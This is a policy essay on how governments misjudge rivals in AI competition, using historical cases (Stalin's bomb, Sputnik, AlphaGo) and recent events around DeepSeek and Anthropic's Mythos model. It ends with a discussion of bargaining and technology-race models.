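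The United States began its atomic bomb project out of fear that Germany would build a bomb. British intelligence had largely concluded by early 1944 that Germany had no serious bomb programme, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, wanted proof. An American mission found it that November in papers that German physicists had left in Strasbourg. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American project because Germany was no longer a competitor, but almost everyone else kept working. By then the project had its own factories and was well under way, and the United States was also fighting Japan.

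By Jervis's calculation, the Allied decision was probably right in 1941 or 1942, when nobody could rule out a German bomb and losing such a race might have meant losing the war. That argument was much weaker by the end of 1944.

### What American officers noticed

American intelligence had a mixed record of interpreting foreign military innovation between the wars, according to *A Balanced View of Military Intelligence during the Interwar Years* (Forest, 2003), a review of Thomas Mahnken's *Uncovering Ways of War* (2002). Mahnken's book examines nine cases of innovation in the Japanese, German and British armed forces between 1918 and 1941.

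American officers learned a good deal about German and British tank forces and used that knowledge in organising their own. They watched Japanese landings in China and used what they saw in designing American landing craft. They were much worse at assessing German air doctrine and missiles, and the new weapons and methods that Japan devised to offset Western technology.

Mahnken found that intelligence agencies were better at following established weapons than at searching for new ones, and that they paid more attention to weapons already proven in combat. They also recognised an innovation more easily if their own armed services were exploring it than if those services had ignored or rejected it. For example, the American naval attaché in Tokyo reported on Japan's oxygen-driven torpedo in 1940, but the US Navy's weapons experts did not believe that such a torpedo could work.

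The evidence for these patterns is only suggestive. Forest notes that Japanese secrecy also hid a great deal. German officers, by contrast, were on close terms with American attachés, who learned some of the Germans' best-kept secrets. Nine cases are too few to separate the effects of secrecy from those of the observers' own interests.

If Mahnken's patterns hold for AI, American agencies should be good at tracking large Chinese language models, because American companies build them too. They should be worse at judging brain-inspired AI or general learning in robots, which CSET counts among China's other routes to AGI. Because they pay more attention to proven weapons, they would also follow drones, which analysts can watch in Ukraine, more closely than software that no one has yet used in a war.

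### Three countries in 2019

In a 2019 Foreign Policy article, *Whoever Predicts the Future Will Win the AI Arms Race*, Adrian Pecotic compared national theories of AI and judged China the most ambitious about general AI, the United States cautious, and Russia focused on weapons. Today most analysts would call the United States the most ambitious about AGI. Brookings and Chan's House testimony describe China as mainly interested in applications.

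American beliefs clearly changed. Horowitz left general AI out of his 2018 analysis because he thought it too distant to matter, but after ChatGPT many in Washington came to think it was imminent. The change was larger in government than in the companies. Altman was reportedly already warning intelligence officials about a Chinese AGI project in 2017. If Pecotic had ranked companies rather than governments, the United States might have come first even then.

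A comparable change in China is harder to find. A commenter on the latest five-year plan traced its phrase for general AI to plans from 2017. Chinese leaders wanted wide use of AI as well as scientific breakthroughs then, and they still do. China could have lost first place in Pecotic's ranking simply because the United States moved past it.

Analysts' idea of what an AGI programme looks like also changed. In 2019 they had little evidence except statements of ambition, and China published ambitious plans. After ChatGPT they looked for huge clusters of chips used to train language models, which is how American companies pursue AGI. By then, export controls had limited how many such clusters China could build. Even if Chinese leaders' hopes for AGI had stayed the same, they would have seemed less interested in it in 2024 than in 2019.

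The best explanation is probably that American beliefs changed a lot, while Chinese beliefs changed less than outsiders' readings of them did. CNAS's finding that AGI is becoming a higher priority in Beijing suggests that Chinese beliefs have recently moved somewhat towards Pecotic's view of them. He may have been too early or given too much weight to official plans.

Russia illustrates how little a leader's speeches reveal. In 2017 Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world, which sounds like the frontier bet. Pecotic instead saw a government interested in using AI to improve its weapons, and Russia's heavy use of drones in Ukraine is consistent with his reading. But the drone use doesn't show that Russian leaders think frontier models are unimportant. Russia has far fewer chips and AI companies than the United States or China, and sanctions made Western chips harder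 to buy after its full-scale invasion in 2022. A government in that position would probably concentrate on weapons whatever it believed about frontier models.

### Whether the AI race began as a fiction

An article by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke described the AGI race as one between American companies. In his 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Ó hÉigeartaigh argues more broadly that Americans prepared for a Chinese dash to AGI that was not happening, and that their preparations could persuade China to start one.

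*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as accepting that AI might at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. He could therefore agree with Aschenbrenner about what a superintelligence might do and still disagree with him about Beijing's aims.

Chinese companies do pursue AGI. DeepSeek's founder puts it ahead of profit, and Amadori and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report that Alibaba's chief executive had made it his company's primary objective. These examples are the most obvious objection to the claim of a self-fulfilling prophecy, but they can't refute it alone, because such a prophecy also ends with the rival doing what people feared. Testing the claim requires evidence of when and why the Chinese effort began.

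There is little evidence that Chinese leaders were racing towards AGI before American officials said they were. Some Chinese scientists wanted to build general AI, and official plans left room for it, but neither amounts to a national race. Still, there was some real Chinese ambition for the Americans to exaggerate, so it would be fairer to call the race an exaggeration than a fiction.

There is better evidence that Americans acted on the belief and then took the results as confirmation. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) argues that people use claims about a race to justify spending and restrictions, then cite the spending and restrictions as proof of the race. Its example is the H800, a chip that Nvidia weakened to meet American export rules for China. After DeepSeek trained R1 on H800s, a House committee took its success as a sign that the controls had gaps, which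 was an argument for tightening them, while Xinhua concluded that the controls had failed and that sanctions only push Chinese companies to innovate.

Each government found support in R1 for what it already believed. R1 used far less computing power than people assumed its American rivals needed. This might have weakened the belief that whoever had the biggest data centres would win, but American officials concluded that they should build faster.

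Liu and Widder also found the idea of a race in China, where Xinhua celebrated R1 as an "arrival out of nowhere" that had put China ahead of the United States. Ordinary users were less impressed by talk of a national contest. People on Reddit discussed Nvidia's share price, and engineers on the Chinese site Zhihu pointed out that DeepSeek still depended on Nvidia's CUDA software. The study covers news articles and online comments, so it is evidence of how people described the model but can't establish whether laboratories or governments are racing.

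The weakest part of the case is the claim that American policy is pushing China towards AGI. Chinese companies may have adopted that goal because ChatGPT worked and made its owner rich, which would have happened even if Washington had never mentioned a race. Beijing began pushing for domestic chips before the United States imposed export controls, and its refusal of Nvidia's H200 chip suggests that it has not accepted the American view of AGI. At most, American policy has begun to create the race that Washington predicted.

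Jervis's work suggests that leaders usually attribute a rival's unwelcome actions to its ambitions and overlook the possibility that it is reacting to what they did. They also assume that the rival understands their intentions. American officials who see the chip controls as defensive may therefore take a large Chinese training cluster as proof of a long-held plan, even if Chinese officials built it because of the controls.

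### Reducing the chance of error

Some of the safeguards Jervis proposed would suit AI well. One is to write down in advance what evidence would count for and against a belief. An agency that thinks China is racing to AGI could record now how it expects Beijing to divide chips between training laboratories and city services next year. If Beijing then favoured city services, the agency would have to explain its mistake instead of adjusting its theory to fit the result.

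He also advised leaders to be suspicious when logically unrelated beliefs all support the same policy. In the debate over banning nuclear tests, supporters of a ban tended to think that fallout was very harmful and that further testing would do little to improve weapons, while opponents tended to think the reverse. AI policy also involves separate questions: whether superintelligence is near, whether China is racing towards it, and whether chip controls work. An official who answers yes to all three may be right, but should check whether the evidence for each answer is convincing on its own.

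A third safeguard is to have someone argue the unpopular view, preferably someone who believes it. In 1962 several ships with unusually large hatches sailed to Cuba riding high in the water, which meant their cargo was bulky but light. Jervis thought that only an analyst trying to prove the Soviet Union would take great risks was likely to notice this and infer that the ships carried missiles. A government could assign one team to prove that China is racing to AGI and another to prove that it is not.

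Such teams take people from other work and cause disputes, and Jervis did not claim that they would eliminate misperception. Their employer's interests may also influence their conclusions. Jervis noted that the CIA's view of the Cold War gave great importance to the kind of work the CIA did. An agency whose budget depends on a race with China, or a company that sells models to the government, would have a similar reason to find evidence of that race.

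## When alarm comes and what triggers it

An intelligence agency can follow a rival's technology accurately for years while its government does nothing about it. First a capability comes into existence, then a rival learns of it, then the rival's leaders come to believe that it matters, and finally they act. Good spying shortens the wait before a rival learns of the capability, but it can't make leaders believe that the capability matters. In the Soviet Union's response to the atomic bomb, reaching that belief took the longest.

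The moments don't always come in that order. Spies may report a weapons programme before it has produced a weapon, and leaders facing an anxious public may act on a threat they privately doubt.

### Stalin's bomb

Most Soviet physicists moved to war work in 1941, and nuclear research stopped. Georgy Flerov, a young physicist, wanted to restart it but could not persuade his colleagues or any officials. The New York Review of Books recounts that he became more determined when he noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear physics. He correctly concluded that the Americans had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to argue for a Soviet one.

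The Soviet government already knew more than Flerov did. Its spies had obtained the Maud report of 1941, in which a committee of British scientists concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible and could be ready by the end of 1943. Until then, according to Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb geographies*, the Soviets had assumed that nobody could develop such a weapon in the foreseeable future. The reports persuaded the Kremlin to put the physicist Igor Kurchatov in charge of building one.

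But the programme stayed small. In the spring of 1944 Kurchatov's laboratory employed fewer than 100 people, a tiny fraction of the American project's workforce. By the early summer of 1945 Soviet spies had supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb the Americans were about to test, but Stalin still did not treat the work as urgent.

*Stalin and the bomb* (Holloway, 1994) describes how the Soviet crash effort began only after the United States destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. Two weeks later, the State Defense Committee (1945) ordered that a Special Committee be set up to supervise nuclear research and the development of a bomb. Lavrentii Beria, who oversaw the police, ran the new committee, which could issue binding instructions to other departments and take its proposals straight to Stalin. By the late 1940s the atomic industry employed hundreds of thousands of people, including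 construction workers, according to Physics Today. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Soviet physicists learned little from Hiroshima that spies had not already told them, but Stalin learned that the bomb worked, that the Americans would use it, and that everyone else now knew the Americans had it. Beria had reportedly suspected that some of the earlier intelligence was disinformation, which would have been reasonable when nobody had seen such a weapon.

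The delay had other causes besides disbelief. In 1942 German armies were deep inside Russia, and a leader who was certain the bomb would work might still have put tanks first. The Soviet Union also had very little uranium until it found stocks in occupied Germany in 1945. But Germany surrendered in May 1945, and Stalin did not give the bomb priority until three months later.

Stalin's delay was nearly four years if counted from the Maud report, but only five weeks if counted from the first American test in July 1945. He doubted the weapon until it was shown to work. Few leaders would spend a large part of a war economy on an unproven weapon, although Roosevelt did, partly out of fear of a German bomb.

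The small programme turned out to be valuable anyway. When Stalin finally wanted a bomb, Kurchatov already had trained people and a stolen design.

### Sputnik and the missile gap

American leaders and voters reacted to Soviet rockets much faster, and their alarm went well beyond the facts. On 26 August 1957 the Soviet news agency TASS announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile, which could carry a warhead to the United States. The American public took little notice. On 4 October a rocket of the same type put Sputnik into orbit. The satellite was a harmless 84-kilogram ball with a radio transmitter, but amateurs could pick up its signal, so nobody could dismiss it as propaganda.

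Five days after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, President Eisenhower told reporters that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions, "not one iota". Congress and the press were far more worried. Lyndon Johnson opened Senate hearings in November, and a panel of outside experts, the Gaither committee, warned the president that American bombers could soon be vulnerable to Soviet missiles.

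Within a year of Sputnik, the United States had founded NASA and ARPA (later DARPA) and begun spending federal money on science education. Eisenhower agreed to much of this without sharing the public's fear, so policy can change before a country's top leader shares the alarm.

The fear then shifted to missile numbers. In August 1958 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. The analysts were describing Soviet industry's capacity to build missiles, but politicians tended to repeat such figures as forecasts of actual production. Khrushchev encouraged them by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages.

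In September 1961, US intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet missile launchers to between 10 and 25. The Soviet Union actually had about four operational missiles, while the United States had dozens. Soviet engineers had found their first model too large and too slow to fuel, and the Soviet Union was delaying most of its deployment until a better one was ready.

Eisenhower had doubted the missile gap for years, partly because photographs from U-2 spy planes showed no large deployment. But the planes had covered only part of the Soviet Union, and he could not publish the pictures without admitting to the flights. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960 and won. The following year, photographs from the first spy satellites showed that the gap did not exist.

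Hiroshima and Sputnik were both public demonstrations, and each persuaded people whom written reports had not. Hiroshima made Stalin's view of the bomb more accurate, bringing it closer to what his spies had been telling him. Sputnik made beliefs about the number of Soviet rockets less accurate. It was good evidence that the Soviet Union had a powerful rocket, but it also made high estimates of how many easier to accept, although it was very poor evidence for them.

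### AlphaGo and DeepSeek

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go by four games to one. Go originated in China, where more than 280 million people reportedly watched the match. Sixteen months later China published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Two professors who had advised the Chinese government told the New York Times that AlphaGo had made a deep impression on politicians there. Elsa Kania, a specialist on the Chinese military, found that AlphaGo's victory also led the military to hold high-level seminars, and that some strategists took it as a sign that machines could help commanders make decisions.

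AlphaGo's win at Go probably raised AI's priority in China, but the idea of a national AI policy was older. The State Council had included AI in an industrial plan in 2015, and in May 2016 ministries published a three-year AI programme, so soon after the match that they must have begun work before it. Chinese planners could also read the AI reports that the Obama White House issued that October. The response also did not closely match the trigger, since a laboratory's success at a board game led to a plan that was largely about industry.

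DeepSeek's rise caused a similar shock in Washington, about a month after specialists could have seen it coming. In late December 2024 the company published V3, the model underlying R1, with a technical paper estimating that the final training run had cost less than $6 million in computing time. R1 followed on 20 January 2025. A week later, DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's American download chart and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day. That evening, President Trump called DeepSeek's release a "wake-up call". The fall in share prices seems to have alarmed more politicians than the technical paper did.

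Much of the US policy that looks like a response to DeepSeek began before the crash on 27 January. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project, at the White House on 21 January. Trump signed the order that commissioned the AI Action Plan on 23 January.

After the alarm over DeepSeek's R1 model, several federal agencies and states banned DeepSeek from their devices. In April the administration began requiring licences for sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within earlier export limits. Officials had reportedly considered restricting the H20 before R1 was released, so DeepSeek may only have strengthened the case for doing so. By July the administration had reversed itself and said it would allow the sales.

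That same month, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that Chinese AI now competed at the global frontier. If the alarm had been only about China's competitiveness, it should have outlasted the chip restriction.

### Mythos, seen from Beijing

Anthropic publicly announced Mythos on 7 April 2026, so Chinese officials did not need spies to learn that it existed. Chinese technology writers mostly believed the company's claims. ChinaTalk found few who vocally doubted them, even though some Chinese users call Anthropic's Claude models "anti-China AI". Within ten days, the trade newspaper 中国电子报 (China Electronics News, 2026) reported that people in the industry were comparing Mythos to a nuclear weapon for cyberspace. It also described an opportunity for Chinese security companies with their own models.

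Anthropic immediately refused a Chinese think tank representative's request for access to Mythos, according to a New York Times report relayed in The European Conservative's *Anthropic Rejects Chinese Access to Restricted “Mythos” AI Model*. Chinese officials could therefore know roughly what Mythos did but could not test it on their own banks.

Commentary from Beijing soon used Mythos as another argument for technological self-reliance, which Chinese officials had pursued for decades. Li (2026), in *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives*, described Anthropic's select list of users as "an exclusive AI club" and concluded that China needed technology it controlled itself. Li Yan works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank affiliated with the Ministry of State Security, so the article indicates what the security establishment is willing to have people say.

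Signs of more specific worry appeared in June. Trivium China's *Tsinghua and the regulators huddle over Mythos’ threat to finance* (2026) reported that nearly 100 people from regulators, banks, brokerages and technology companies attended a seminar on the danger Mythos posed to finance. That month Zhou Haibing, a vice minister at China's main planning agency, said China would "strengthen prevention" of AI risks, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. ChinaTalk also cites a Reuters report of 7 July that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models.

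At the World AI Conference later in July, Xi Jinping called for risk warnings and emergency response, and for AI that "always remains under human control". In September the minister of state security was still urging officials to speed up the creation of a system for managing AI security risks, which suggests he thought the existing arrangements were inadequate.

Chinese companies kept releasing powerful models. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, published GLM 5.2 after Mythos appeared, and Moonshot AI published Kimi K3. ChinaTalk notes that neither release drew visible official scrutiny. OODA Loop's *China Has Matched Anthropic in Cybersecurity, Resetting AI Race* reports that security researchers found a Zhipu model released in June could match the newest American models at finding security bugs. The Chinese security company Qihoo 360 also unveiled Tulongfeng, which its promoters present as China's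 answer to Mythos, according to *Who Controls the Cognitive Infrastructure?* (Preziosa, 2026). If Chinese officials were frightened in April, these releases gave them some reason to be less frightened by summer.

The documented record contains many statements and very little new policy. The limits on foreign access were only under consideration in July, as were the sanctions on American AI firms in August. China may not need a new law, though. Compliance Week points out that Beijing has controlled the release of models through a filing system since 2023. Regulators could tighten that system through private conversations with a few companies, and outsiders would see only a late or weakened model.

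Chinese diplomats' statements that autumn reveal less about alarm, because they were responses to American accusations and proposals. On 9 September, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning responded to the claim that six Chinese companies had copied American models on an industrial scale. She said she had not read the reports, and she credited China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation (Global Times, *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China*, 2026).

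Five days later another spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, rejected "fearmongering" when reporters asked about Amodei's essay on slowing AI (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). The government could have given these answers whether it thought Mythos was harmless or was rushing to copy it. None of the officials quoted in these reports was from the military, so their statements are weak evidence of what the PLA thinks.

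The US government did more, and sooner. In May, Paul Lyons, a senior Pentagon cyber official, said that models like Mythos meant "not evolutionary warfare, but revolutionary warfare", CyberScoop reported. In June, a body of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that the timeline for AI-powered attacks was months, not years, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*.

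According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, that month's short-lived export order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* suggests that Mythos also "spooked" American officials into opening a dialogue with China on safeguards. If so, alarm about an American model made Washington more willing to talk to its rival.

### Secret methods and public warnings

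The American government learned of the capability behind the cryptography results of late 2026 well before any rival could. Anthropic had publicly announced a milder result that July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how the company's researchers had used Mythos to weaken HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers, which no working system depended on. Foreign governments therefore already knew that such models could find new flaws in encryption.

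The later findings were more serious and much more secret. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected systems, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

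On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) had already told operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography faster, ahead of a 1 January deadline (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to switch in several years, but moved the date up to the first half of 2027. These changes came within months of the discovery. The companies that found the weaknesses could demonstrate them to officials, which Flerov could not do for Stalin.

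Chinese state media reported the warning within a day or two. Xinhua carried the NSA's description of a "major threat", and CGTN's *NSA and Big Tech sound alarm over AI threat to encryption* (2026) opened with an American executive's plea not to underestimate the threat. In Science and Technology Daily, a newspaper of China's science ministry, the reporter Hu Dingkun noted that the American agencies had written of "companies" and "discoveries" in the plural, and inferred that they knew of more than the research Anthropic had already published.

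The inference was correct, since the two companies confirmed that these weaknesses were unrelated to Anthropic's published papers. Flerov had reasoned in much the same way in 1942, when he inferred from missing papers that a secret existed. Hu also reported that the head of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, had said people should assume the problem affected everything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, two of the most common systems.

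So China learned very quickly that a capability existed, but not how it worked. Chinese security officials might reasonably wonder whether American intelligence could use the weaknesses before anyone fixed them. Washington had a defensive reason to tell its own agencies first, but Beijing can't check that it was the only one. A rival may be more alarmed when it knows a secret exists but has to guess the details than when it knows them.

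Hu's article mentions no Chinese policy response, and a few days is too short a time to expect one. ChinaTechNews' *China Counterattacks Western Quantum Threats With New Open-Source Cryptography Engine* (2026) reports that in August, before the warning, a group including a state consortium led by China Telecom launched PQMagic, a project to build Chinese post-quantum cryptography, and gave quantum computers as the reason. If China now moves faster, this earlier plan will be part of the reason, so it will be hard to tell how much the warning contributed.

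Chinese researchers are working on the same problems, which makes it less likely that American laboratories will keep such findings to themselves. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) reported that a team from universities in Finland and China credited Chinese AI models with helping to find 63 weaknesses in technologies meant to protect data from future computers. The team rated 25 of them critical.

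### Whether a state's bet affects the timing

A state might be slow to worry about a rival's progress in an area that its own leaders doubt is decisive. A state that prioritizes AI adoption might then react late to a rival's frontier models, and one that prioritizes frontier models might react late to a rival's factories. The table lists how long each government took to change policy after it could have known about the development.

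| Case | What the government could know, and when | First notable policy change | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet response to the atomic bomb | A British report called a bomb feasible, late 1941 | Crash programme, August 1945 | Nearly four years |
| American response to Soviet rockets | TASS announced a missile test, August 1957 | ARPA founded, February 1958 | Over five months |
| Chinese response to AlphaGo | Lee Sedol's defeat, March 2016 | National AI plan, July 2017 | Sixteen months |
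| American response to DeepSeek | V3 published, December 2024 | H20 licences, April 2025 | Under four months |
| Chinese response to Mythos | Anthropic's announcement, April 2026 | Limits still under discussion in July 2026 | At least three months |

Washington's reaction to DeepSeek fits the expectation fairly well. American officials worried about a cheap model that came close to American ones, and much less about the Chinese local governments that were using it. Chinese factories had also been adding robots for more than a decade without causing anything like the alarm that DeepSeek's R1 did. The Commerce Department did open an investigation into imported robots in September 2025, but that was an ordinary trade inquiry.

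A simpler explanation is that AI models are released and rockets are launched on a particular day, while robots arrive in factories a few thousand at a time. A president therefore sees no single day's news showing that something has changed. A state that has bet on adoption might be just as slow to notice a rival's factories, because it would also have no event to react to.

CNAS (2026) urged Washington to judge Chinese AI by what it can do rather than by how far it trails the leading models. A model six months behind the leader can still help a hacker break into a hospital's network. Officials who rely on a frontier lead could miss that threat if they watch only the size of the lead. CNAS wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each advanced Chinese release.

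China's response to Mythos is less clear evidence for the expectation about adoption. Beijing was slower than Washington to change policy in public, but an American company could show American officials the model, while Chinese officials had to rely on a blog post and rumour.

Wide adoption may make alarm come sooner. The more a country's banks, hospitals and city offices depend on software, the more it has to fear from a model that finds flaws in software. The June seminar, for instance, was about finance. A better expectation is that a state with an adoption bet reacts quickly to frontier models that threaten what it has already adopted, and slowly to those that are only a sign of greater intelligence to come. Mythos is consistent with this, but the idea comes partly from Mythos, so it needs testing on another case.

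Five cases are also too few to separate the effect of a government's bet from the effects of its access to information, its wealth and whether it was at war. The sample is biased too, because historians write about the times leaders were alarmed and seldom about the many foreign inventions that officials studied and rightly ignored.

Dating belief is harder still. Leaders rarely record the day they changed their minds, so historians often infer it from the day they acted. This tends to make the delay between knowing and believing look longer than it was, because it includes any time leaders were convinced but unable to act. Stalin's case is more reliable than the others because his order came so soon after Hiroshima, though war and a shortage of uranium explain some of the delay even there. If alarm tends to come late and suddenly, leaders may have little time to find alternatives to attacking.

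In an interview published by the Nuclear Museum, Holloway recalled that when he first studied Soviet nuclear policy, he had little more than official statements, opaque military writing and information from the US government until "things opened up" in the late 1980s. The Soviet records took more than 40 years to appear, and outsiders judging Beijing's alarm in 2026 have much the same kinds of sources as he had at first.

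## How different bets change the intensity of a race

If two governments disagree about which part of AI matters, each can look at the same facts and conclude that it is winning.

This example uses made-up numbers. States A and B each have 100 units to spend on AI, which they divide between frontier models and adoption. A state's power equals w times its frontier spending plus (1 − w) times its adoption spending, where w is a number between 0 and 1 that represents how much the frontier matters. Nobody knows the true value of w. State A, which has made the frontier bet, believes w is 0.8 and spends 80 units on the frontier and 20 on adoption. State B, which has made the adoption bet, believes w is 0.2 and spends 20 units on the frontier and 80 on adoption.

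A calculates its own power as 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20 = 68, and B's as 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 80 = 32. B uses its own value of w and calculates that it leads A by 68 to 32. Neither is alarmed, even though each knows exactly what the other is spending.

| Frontier/adoption spending | If w is 0.2 | If w is 0.5 | If w is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 80/20, B 20/80 | A 32, B 68 | 50 each | A 68, B 32 |
| Both 80/20 | 32 each | 50 each | 68 each |
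| Both 50/50 | 50 each | 50 each | 50 each |

If w proves to be 0.8, B discovers it is 36 behind. Suppose spending adds up from year to year and A carries on as before. Even if B moved all 100 units to the frontier, it would gain only 12 on A each year and need three years to catch up. The disagreement kept the race calm, but it left B with a shock and a long period of weakness.

If both states had believed from the start that w was 0.8, both would have spent 80/20 and been level at 68. This agreement would have made them race harder, because each would have faced an equally strong rival and any extra spending by one would have put the other behind.

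An even split yields 50 whatever w is. If B had divided its money evenly while A spent 80/20, B would have been 18 behind instead of 36 at a w of 0.8. A government that thought 0.2 and 0.8 equally likely would expect 50 on average from any split, so it could hedge with an even split and avoid the risk of ending up with 32 without lowering its average.

The formula is crude because it implies that a state sure of its belief should put everything into one kind of spending. In practice, the first units of either kind probably help more than the last. One way to allow for this is to raise frontier spending to the power w and adoption spending to the power 1 − w, then multiply the two. An 80/20 split is then best for a state that believes w is 0.8. Each state still thinks it is ahead, by 61 to 26, and an even split still yields 50.

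The calm also depends on A seeing B's spending accurately. If A's analysts assume that B splits its spending 80/20 because A does, they will report an evenly matched race that isn't happening. Washington may have made roughly this mistake in believing that China was dashing to AGI.

B can be calm only if it chose its spending freely. If B agreed that w was 0.8 but had too few chips to spend more than 20 on the frontier, it would know it was losing 68 to 32. Chinese leaders who favour adoption because they believe in it should therefore be calmer about American models than leaders who favour it because they lack chips, even if their budgets look the same.

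### What sharing information can settle

Political scientists have mostly studied such disagreements as a cause of war. Both sides lose something in a war, so there should usually be a peaceful settlement that both would prefer. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asks why states sometimes fail to find it. In one of his examples, two states are dividing $100 and a war would cost each $20. If each is certain it would win, each expects $80 from fighting, and no division can give both that much.

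The disagreement between A and B would have a milder form of this effect. Suppose each state's chance of winning a war equals its share of their combined power. Each then gives itself a 68 percent chance and expects $48 from fighting, so a peaceful division must give A between $48 and $52. If they agreed that A had the 68 percent chance, B would settle for as little as $12, and A could receive anything from $48 to $88. Their disagreement shrinks the range of possible bargains from $40 to $4. Two governments that both feel comfortable about AI may therefore find it very hard to agree on anything that depends on who is stronger.

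Fearon attributes these disagreements between rational leaders to private information, such as a secret weapon or a promise from an ally. The two sides could share what they know and arrive at the same estimate. They often don't, because a state may exaggerate its strength to gain concessions or hide its strength to protect a military plan. A rival learns little from an announcement that costs nothing, since a weak state would make the same one, but it learns more from a costly step such as mobilising troops.

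But A and B are not hiding anything. A could show B every chip in its laboratories, and B would still think laboratories matter less than factories. Fearon accepts that analysts with the same facts might disagree about what a new technology will do in battle. He calls this bounded rationality, meaning people differ in how well they cope with a complicated world. He leaves it out of his explanation because, under his strict definition of rationality, people with identical information should reach identical conclusions.

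In *Divergent Beliefs in “Bargaining and the Nature of War”*, Smith and Stam (2006) defend a model that drops this requirement. In the model, first published in 2004, two nations start with different priors (beliefs held before seeing the evidence) about which would win a fight to the end, and this difference is itself a basic cause of war. Smith and Stam use the model to study how rational opponents might settle such a disagreement as they fight. A national theory is much like a prior. Two governments can share all their facts and still hold different theories, because each interprets the facts through its own theory.

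In *The Common Priors Assumption*, Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay (2005) object that blaming wars on different priors explains too little and is close to saying that nations fight because they like to. If priors come from education, culture and experience, they come from information, and a theorist should explain how that information led two countries to different beliefs.

They use Smith and Stam's case of two countries watching a new weapon in someone else's war to show that the same news can create a disagreement. In their version, the countries share a prior over six possible situations, but experience has taught each to tell different situations apart. After both learn the same fact about the weapon, one puts the chance of a particular side winning a later war at a half, and the other puts it at a third. In a second version, both begin at a third and rule out the same possibility, but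 only one then moves to a half.

Fey and Ramsay add that such countries would eventually agree if they learned enough. But a government cannot convey decades of industrial and military experience in a briefing, as it could a count of its chips. On either account, exchanging data would be slow to end a disagreement about w. A public demonstration of what the technology can do might end it much sooner, as the bombing of Hiroshima did for Stalin.

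### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) uses a mathematical model to show that openness about capabilities can also increase the danger. In the model, two states compete to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each receives a random research capability, then chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance is its capability minus its safety level. The winner uses the technology. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, the technology has a 70 percent chance of working and otherwise causes a disaster that harms both states equally.

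A state's payoff is 1 if it wins and the technology works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus "enmity" if its rival wins safely. Enmity measures how much the state loses by coming second. At an enmity of 0.9, the payoff for coming second is 0.1, barely better than a disaster. Enmity can be high because the states are old enemies or because the technology would make the loser very insecure.

The state with the better performance usually wins, but luck plays a part. If the two performances are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability e^(mk₁) ÷ (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)), where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. When m is 1, a lead of 0.5 in performance gives a 62 percent chance of winning, and when m is 10 it gives 99 percent. States cut more corners as m rises, because a little extra speed then improves their chance of winning much more.

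Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three cases: each state knows both capabilities, each knows only its own, or neither knows even its own. When both capabilities are public and m is extremely high, the leader gives up just enough safety to keep its rival from overtaking. Its safety level equals its lead in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.9, a leader that is 0.9 ahead chooses complete safety, while one that is 0.09 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.1, which means a 90 percent chance of disaster.

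When capabilities are secret, weak states cause most of the danger. A state that knows it is weak expects a stronger rival and cuts corners on safety to make up the difference. The danger is greatest when both states are weak and neither knows that the other is. Publishing their capabilities would lead states with very different capabilities to take fewer risks, but it would push closely matched states to take more. In a simulation with high enmity, publication made the race safer when m was below about 6 and more dangerous above that. States that didn't know any state's capability, including their own, were always at least as safe as states that knew only their own.

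*Racing to the precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a similar race without luck, so the state with the best performance always wins. It found that when enmity is high, public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge. Emery-Xu and colleagues get the same result when m is very high, but the opposite when research depends more on chance. The 2016 paper's warning about openness therefore applies mainly to races that a small lead would settle.

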